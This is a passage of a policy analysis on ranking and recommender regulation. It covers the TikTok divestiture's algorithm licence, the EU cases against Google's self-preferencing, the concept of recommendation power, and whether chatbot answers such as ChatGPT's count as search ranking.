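The first doubt is whether the licence involves continuing cooperation with ByteDance. If ByteDance handed over one copy of the software and then withdrew, the venture could argue that it operates the algorithm alone. If ByteDance keeps sending updates, that looks much more like cooperation. The plan in September 2025 was for Oracle to license a copy, according to the Associated Press' *Larry Ellison's Oracle set to spearhead U.S. oversight of TikTok algorithm* (2025). Four months after the deal, Senator Edward Markey was still asking the venture in a letter which kind of licence it was, and whether it covered candidate generation, ranking and moderation or only some of them (Markey, 2026).

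The next safeguard, source code review, would be slow. Markey cites a Justice Department official who put TikTok's code at two billion lines and relayed Oracle's estimate that a review would take three years. That is about 1.8 million lines a day, without counting updates. The official also doubted that reviewers could distinguish malicious code from ordinary commercial ranking. Markey adds that a harmful change could be disguised as an urgent security fix, forcing the venture to choose between checking the update and protecting its users.

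The value of retraining as a safeguard depends on which parts of the system it reaches. Training on American data changes the model's predictions, but not necessarily the rules that adjust scores afterwards. Suppose the software halved the score of every video on a subject that Beijing dislikes. Retraining might raise the predicted interest in one such video from 0.50 to 0.60, but its score would rise only from 0.25 to 0.30. An ordinary video with a predicted interest of 0.35 would still rank above it. Nobody has publicly shown that TikTok contains such a rule.

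FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on China, warns that ByteDance's control of the source code may let it manipulate the feed. The best check would be to test the feed's output, as European investigators did. Researchers could, for example, post matched videos on sensitive and neutral subjects and compare their reach. The venture has promised outside audits, but the standards it names concern privacy and cybersecurity, so a company could meet all of them and still run a slanted feed.

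### The lawsuit and the Justice Department

Three people have asked the federal appeals court in Washington to rule that the deal broke the Act. Two own shares in Google's parent company or Meta, and the third is a former ByteDance employee who uses the name John Doe. Tan, Reid and Doe (2026) allege in *Procedural Motions (1) for Leave to File Amended Petition* that the venture has too few engineers and depends on ByteDance's staff to maintain the app. They also allege that the venture's data scientists work with colleagues in China on searches of American data, and that the results often go back to ByteDance.

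All three have a financial interest in the outcome, and no court has tested their account. But they can quote TikTok's own lawyers, who told the same court in 2024 that new engineers would need years to learn the code. They also observe that Apple's store lists the same app in the United States, Russia and Pakistan. This is easy to check but is weaker evidence, because one app can connect to different ranking systems in different countries.

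The government asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the petitioners had sued too late and had not suffered the right kind of harm. Neither argument concerns whether the licence is lawful. In July 2026 the court passed the request to the judges who will hear the case, and it was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Case*.

The Justice Department has defended the arrangement in an opinion on a separate 2022 law that kept TikTok off federal employees' devices. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) concluded that ByteDance no longer "developed" the American app because the venture was retraining the app's algorithm, and no longer "owned" it because a 19.9% stake is not a controlling one. Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) mocked the second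 conclusion with a headline claiming that "owned" no longer means "owned".

The first conclusion is the weaker one. Retraining a model isn't the same as writing the software around it, and the opinion doesn't discuss the licence. The opinion's facts come from a letter by the venture's own general counsel, who wrote that ByteDance's staff may not "directly" access American data. That could be true even if, as Doe alleges, the venture's employees run searches and send back the results. *Rescission of M-23-13* (Vought, 2026) allowed TikTok on government devices again in August 2026.

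### Two views of state security

The Chinese and American governments both assume that whoever controls a popular feed can influence a population. China's provisions list national security among their purposes and require filings from services that can sway public opinion or mobilise people. American officials feared that Beijing would use TikTok to influence Americans, though they told the courts they had no specific intelligence that it had done so in the United States.

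The evidence for the shared assumption is mixed. X's ranked feed shifted some users' political attitudes in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, but most other experiments found less effect. None tested what happens when a state secretly promotes one position for years, so officials in both countries are acting on a risk that nobody has measured.

The two countries also measure control differently. The American Act sets its threshold at 20% of the shares, although it also covers companies under a foreign owner's direction. In China, according to Legis1, a firm backed by the internet regulator owns 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary that holds licences to some of the company's core Chinese technology, and the stake comes with a board seat. If a government can gain a say with 1%, a foreign owner that keeps 19.9% and a board seat may still have influence.

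*TikTok reversal exposes limits of security claims* (2026), an article in the state-run China Daily, reported experts' view that the American restrictions had depended largely on ownership and geopolitics. Ownership was indeed the explicit test, but that doesn't show that the security worry was insincere. China's own export rule rests on a similar belief that it matters who holds the technology.

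The sale does not stop TikTok's new owners from slanting the feed. Tan, Reid and Doe note that several of the investors or their executives have donated to Trump's political groups or done business with his companies. Those ties don't show that anyone has altered the ranking. If the owners did alter it, the divestiture law would offer no remedy, and the First Amendment might protect the result, since *Anderson* treated TikTok's feed as the company's own expression. The law would not have let ByteDance keep TikTok in the United States even with a chronological feed, but it lets the new owners rank videos however they like.

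## Google Search, from ranked links to generated answers

A company that owns a popular ranking system can use it to promote its other businesses, a practice lawyers call self-preferencing. The European Commission has pursued Google over this since 2010, because Google Search gave the company's own services better placement than competing ones. The practice mostly harms other companies, such as price-comparison sites that depend on Google for visitors.

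Google also puts AI-written summaries above many of its links, and chatbots such as ChatGPT can generate answers from web pages. The software still chooses which pages to use, but the answer isn't a ranked list.

### Google Shopping

A comparison-shopping site gathers offers from many online shops so that buyers can compare prices. Google runs one, now called Google Shopping. In June 2017 the European Commission found that Google had abused its dominance in search by treating rival comparison sites worse than its own.

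The abuse consisted of demoting rival comparison sites in search results while promoting Google's own service. Google's ranking algorithms demoted the rivals partly because comparison sites repeat the shops' product descriptions and so contain little original text. Even the best-placed rival appeared, on average, only on the fourth page of results. Google didn't apply these demotions to its own service, which it showed in a box with pictures and prices at or near the top of the first page.

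According to the Commission, the ten links on the first page received about 95% of clicks on ordinary results, and the first link on the second page about 1%. The Commission also had evidence that position itself affects clicks, since moving the top result to third place cut its clicks by about half. The click shares alone don't show this, because the best results should be near the top anyway.

Traffic to Google's service grew 45-fold in Britain and 35-fold in Germany after the abuse began. Traffic to some rivals suddenly fell by 85% in Britain and by up to 92% in Germany. The drops are better evidence than the growth, because a service that starts small can grow quickly for many reasons.

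Google lost its first appeal in 2021. On 10 September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice dismissed the second, which made the €2.4 billion fine final. The judges relied on the facts that comparison sites got much of their traffic from Google, that people mostly look at the first few results, and that the sites had no good way to replace the visitors they lost. They did not hold that a dominant company may never favour its own services, so a regulator that wants to use the precedent in another market would have to show something similar there.

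Whether Google has ended its antitrust abuse in shopping search is still in dispute. In June 2026 it told a tribunal that it had acted to end the practice, according to Law360's *Google Says Shopping Search Remedy Ended Antitrust Abuse*. A Stockholm court found that the abuse had never stopped and ruled for the Swedish payments company Klarna in a damages case. PPC Land, a news site for advertisers, put Google's loss at £950 million.

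### What EU law means by ranking

The Digital Markets Act of 2022 was meant to speed up such cases. It sets rules in advance for "gatekeepers", the large platforms that the Commission has designated as important gateways between businesses and customers.

The Act defines ranking as the relevance that a search engine gives to its results, or the "relative prominence" that a marketplace, social network, video service or virtual assistant gives to goods or services. The definition applies whatever technology is used and "irrespective of whether only one result is presented or communicated", so it covers a voice assistant that reads out a single suggestion.

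The Digital Services Act defines a recommender system as software that suggests or orders information, while the Digital Markets Act defines ranking by what appears on the screen. Google's shopping box would therefore count as ranking under the Digital Markets Act even if Google had placed it by hand.

Article 6(5) forbids gatekeepers from favouring their own services over other companies' similar services when they rank, index or crawl. They must also apply transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions to ranking.

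### Nine services, including solitaire

On 23 July 2026 the European Commission found that Google Search had broken this rule. The decision, *Case DMA.100193* (2026), lists nine favoured services: comparison shopping, flights, trains, lodging, local places, Google Maps, translation, sports results and games.

According to PPC Land's account of the 153-page decision, the Commission asked whether Google was showing a service distinct from search, whether other companies offered similar services, and whether Google treated its own more favourably. Most of the argument was about what counts as distinct. EU law defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. The Commission held that a box on the results page is a distinct service if it lets people do something else, such as filter and compare hotels, translate a phrase or play solitaire.

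A box can also be separate because its contents come from a different source. Google fills its sports box mainly with data licensed from selected suppliers, rather than with results from a search of the whole web.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, replied that the law lets a search engine return information in any format, including direct answers. It also argued that a search engine never shows every kind of website for a query, and that only evidence about users could show whether they treated a box as a separate service. The Commission accepted that results can take any format, but it judged each box by what it does. This test is easier to apply than a survey of users' beliefs, but it depends heavily on how the regulator describes the box, because "finding a hotel" and "comparing hotels" can describe the same few taps.

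The Commission measured a service's prominence by how often it appears, how much information it shows, its pictures, and what users can do with it. A rival hotel site could therefore have the first ordinary link on the page and still be less prominent than Google's hotel box, which has a map, a calendar and up to four places to stay. Requiring a rival to become Google's business partner to get the same display is not equal treatment either, because it makes the rival a supplier to Google's own service.

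The largest departure from Google Shopping is that the Commission did not have to show that any rival had lost visitors. The new decision therefore does not establish how much traffic the boxes diverted. The change also saved time. The decision came 28 months after the investigation opened, compared with more than six years for Google Shopping.

The fine was €460 million, about 0.13% of Alphabet's annual turnover, although the Act allows up to 10%. Google had 60 days to comply, either by giving similar services the same prominence as its own or by no longer displaying its own so prominently.

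In September Google rolled out redesigned results for hotel, flight, transport and product searches across the European Economic Area (Southern, 2026, *Google Rolls Out Redesigned Search Results Across The EEA*). Rivals such as Expedia and Booking.com can now appear before Google's own services (Mehta, 2026, *Google Search is being forced to change*).

Google said this would make search worse for Europeans. In a July statement published by the travel news site PhocusWire, it had already called the changes "product degradation" because it was removing instant prices and availability for hotels, flights and restaurants. It has also cited a survey of 5,000 European consumers, in which 60% said they had to search longer than before the Act. People's memories of how long they used to search are weak evidence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google made EU search worse, and announced it*, points out that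 every figure behind the September warning came from Google. PPC Land notes that the Commission never ordered Google to remove a feature.

Still, Google has a point about the rule itself. A page that displays every hotel service equally badly would comply with it.

The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) described Google's proposed changes for shopping, hotels and flights as "substantial progress", but the Commission was still assessing Google's plans for sports and shopping advertisements. In July Google was considering an appeal. It risks further penalties of up to 5% of its worldwide turnover if it fails to comply. A *Joint Industry Statement* (2026) from trade groups welcomed the decision but said it remains unresolved how compliance will work in practice.

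### Recommendation power

Article 6(5) protects businesses from unequal treatment, but people who use a search engine have an interest in good advice. *Recommendation Power* (2026), by the legal scholar Jens-Uwe Franck and the economist Martin Peitz, brings both interests into a single concept, built from two kinds of control. Information power comes from selecting and ordering the options that people see. Intermediation power comes from standing between two groups, especially when businesses depend on a platform to reach customers. A platform has recommendation power when it combines the two, steering people's choices while also allocating the visibility that businesses need.

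Google has both information power and intermediation power over many hotels. A famous restaurant critic has only the first, because restaurants can find customers without the critic, and a card network that every shop must accept has only the second, because it doesn't tell anybody where to shop. The concept is narrower than "ranking system" because it excludes a small app whose sellers can easily go elsewhere, but wider because it includes defaults and preinstalled apps, which involve no ranked list.

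Franck and Peitz compare a platform's recommendations with independent advice, which is roughly what an adviser with no stake in the user's choice would suggest. They then name fifteen other objectives that can pull a platform away from this benchmark. Four of them are:

- **Own-offer monetisation**, or making money from the platform's own products, as with Google Shopping.
- **Sponsored recommendation**, where sellers pay for a better place.
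- **Preference learning**, where the platform shows an item partly to find out whether the user likes it.
- **Platform integrity and safety**, which could justify demoting a cheap offer from a suspected fraudster.

The last two show that a departure isn't necessarily wrong. Some exploration improves later recommendations, and most users would be glad to avoid the fraudster.

Independent advice is a very different baseline from a chronological feed. Suppose a booking site scores each hotel out of ten for how well it suits the user, then adds a tenth of a point for every euro of commission.

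| | Suitability | Commission | Site's score | Place on the site | Place with independent advice | Place if newest comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel A | 8 | €5 | 8.5 | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| Hotel B | 7 | €20 | 9.0 | 1st | 2nd | 2nd |
| Hotel C | 5 | €10 | 6.0 | 3rd | 3rd | 1st |

The site ranks Hotel A one place higher than a list of the newest hotels would, but one place lower than independent advice would, to make room for a hotel that pays more commission. The comparison with independent advice is the useful one here, since people don't choose a hotel by when it joined a website.

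Unlike a chronological list, which anyone can produce, independent advice requires a judgment about what the user wants. That judgment is manageable for hotels, where most people care about price, location and cleanliness. It is much harder for a news feed, because there is no political adviser whom everyone would accept as independent.

A platform's motive is also hard to establish from outside. The page would look the same whether Google put its hotel box first because people like it or because it earns Google money. Franck and Peitz observe that users and businesses often can't tell whether a prominent place reflects relevance, payment or self-preferencing. Under Article 6(5), the Commission compares how Google treats two similar services, so it doesn't need to know Google's motive or which hotel is best. As Franck and Peitz put it, the Digital Markets Act constrains the design of recommendations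 without regulating recommendation power as such.

### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot in the Act's top tier, according to Stanciuc (2026), *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, which include assessing and reducing systemic risks.

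Like the Google decision, ChatGPT's designation is based on the idea of a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. ChatGPT can do this because OpenAI has built web search into it. According to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the Act's threshold.

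But the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and many conversations with it involve no search. If someone asks for help with a letter to a landlord, the model may rely entirely on what it learned in training. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case that the chat function falls under the risk assessment anyway, because the Act covers systems "related" to a designated service, but this is not yet settled.

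The European Commission also treats chatbots as search engines under the Digital Markets Act. In July 2026 it ordered Google to share anonymised search data with competing search engines, and its *Alphabet specification proceedings* include chatbots with search functions among the eligible recipients. Google has appealed and warned of "irreversible harm" (Euronews, *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'*, 2026).

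These decisions may help Google, which can now argue that if ChatGPT's answers come from a search engine, so do its own AI summaries. The July decision on self-preferencing left out AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of Google's results, and AI Mode, its chatbot-style search. The Commission is still discussing with Google how the decision's principles apply to them. If an AI Overview is a separate service, Google might have to give other companies' AI answers a comparable place on its page, but if it is ordinary search output, Article 6(5) doesn't restrict where Google puts it.

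The Commission could reply that writing an answer is a different task from finding pages. The argument about sources would be weaker, because a summary draws on the open web, while a sports box is filled with licensed data. It would be stronger if Google came to rely mainly on licensed news. PPC Land reports that a Frankfurt court read the idea of a separate product narrowly in a case about AI Overviews, but acknowledged that it was unresolved whether they count as search results.

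### Which pages get cited, and who clicks

In March 2025 the Pew Research Center recorded the web browsing of 900 adults in the United States. When Google showed an AI summary, people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to the results page and on a link inside the summary in only 1%. When there was no summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits.

For every 1,000 visits, there were about 150 clicks without a summary and 90 with one, so other websites would receive 40% fewer visitors when a summary appears. These figures are observational. Google showed summaries more often for long queries and for questions, and some people making those searches might not have clicked anyway. A fair test would show the summary to a random half of the people who typed the same query, which Google could easily arrange. The figures also predate AI Mode's arrival in Europe.

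The summaries and the standard results linked to similar sources. Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit together supplied 15% of the links in summaries and 17% of those in standard results. These combined figures show no sign of self-preferencing by Google, which owns YouTube.

*Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) compared Google's ordinary results with AI search tools from Google and OpenAI. More than half of the sources in AI Overviews were outside the top ten ordinary results for the same query. A website can therefore rank well among the links but be missing from the answer above them, or appear in the answer without ranking well, so an audit of the links would not reveal which pages the answer used.

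AlgorithmWatch, a European campaign and research group, is using the Digital Services Act's data access rules to investigate whether AI Overviews take visitors away from news sites. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that ChatGPT's designation will allow outsiders to make similar requests of OpenAI. They also think OpenAI's own risk assessment should cover how its citations affect publishers, since the Act names media pluralism among the things large services can endanger.

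### Is a generated answer a ranking?

A chatbot that searches the web usually turns the question into one or more queries, fetches some pages, picks out passages and gives them to the language model, which writes the answer. It might find 40 pages, read eight and cite three. Each step selects a few items from a larger set, as a ranking system does. Stray and colleagues argued similarly in 2023 that search engines, recommenders and language models all allocate people's attention, and that the standards they should meet matter more than what they are called.

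An answer also has less room than a page of links. A person who dislikes the first link can try the second, but a person who gets an answer recommending one hotel can't see which came second. The independent-advice benchmark fits well here because people do ask chatbots for advice. The concern about payment also applies, since OpenAI announced in the summer of 2026 that companies would be able to advertise within ChatGPT across Europe. The EU's definition of ranking applies even to a single result, so it could fairly easily cover a recommendation of one hotel.

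The first argument against treating generated answers as ranking is that rules for ranking wouldn't cover a false sentence that the software wrote itself. In Germany, a surgeon sued over the content of an AI Overview rather than the order of the links. The court dismissed the claim but confirmed that Google can be liable for false information, according to PPC Land.

Another objection is that a model also answers from its training. When it does, there is no inventory of pages to rank at the time of the question, and usually no way to trace a sentence to particular pages. Even when the chatbot has searched, its links are an imperfect record of what influenced the answer, because the model may draw on a page without citing it or cite a page for something it would have written anyway.

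Both sides are partly right, but the system doesn't divide cleanly into a search step governed by ranking rules and a writing step governed by authorship rules. A model that receives eight pages and bases its answer on two of them is still selecting sources as it writes. If OpenAI logged every page that its search step fetched, as Cobbe and Singh proposed for recommendations, a regulator would see the eight pages but not which two the model used.

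A company could measure how much a page influences a chatbot's answers by asking the same question many times with the page available and many times without it. One test in each condition would provide almost no evidence, because a chatbot can give different answers to the same question. If a chatbot recommended a hotel in 60 of 100 answers when it could read a particular review, and in 20 of 100 when it couldn't, the review added about 40 percentage points to the hotel's chance of being recommended. The baseline is the same chatbot without that page, so nobody has to define a neutral answer. Outsiders could run a limited version with their own pages, but only the company can remove somebody else's page from the live system.
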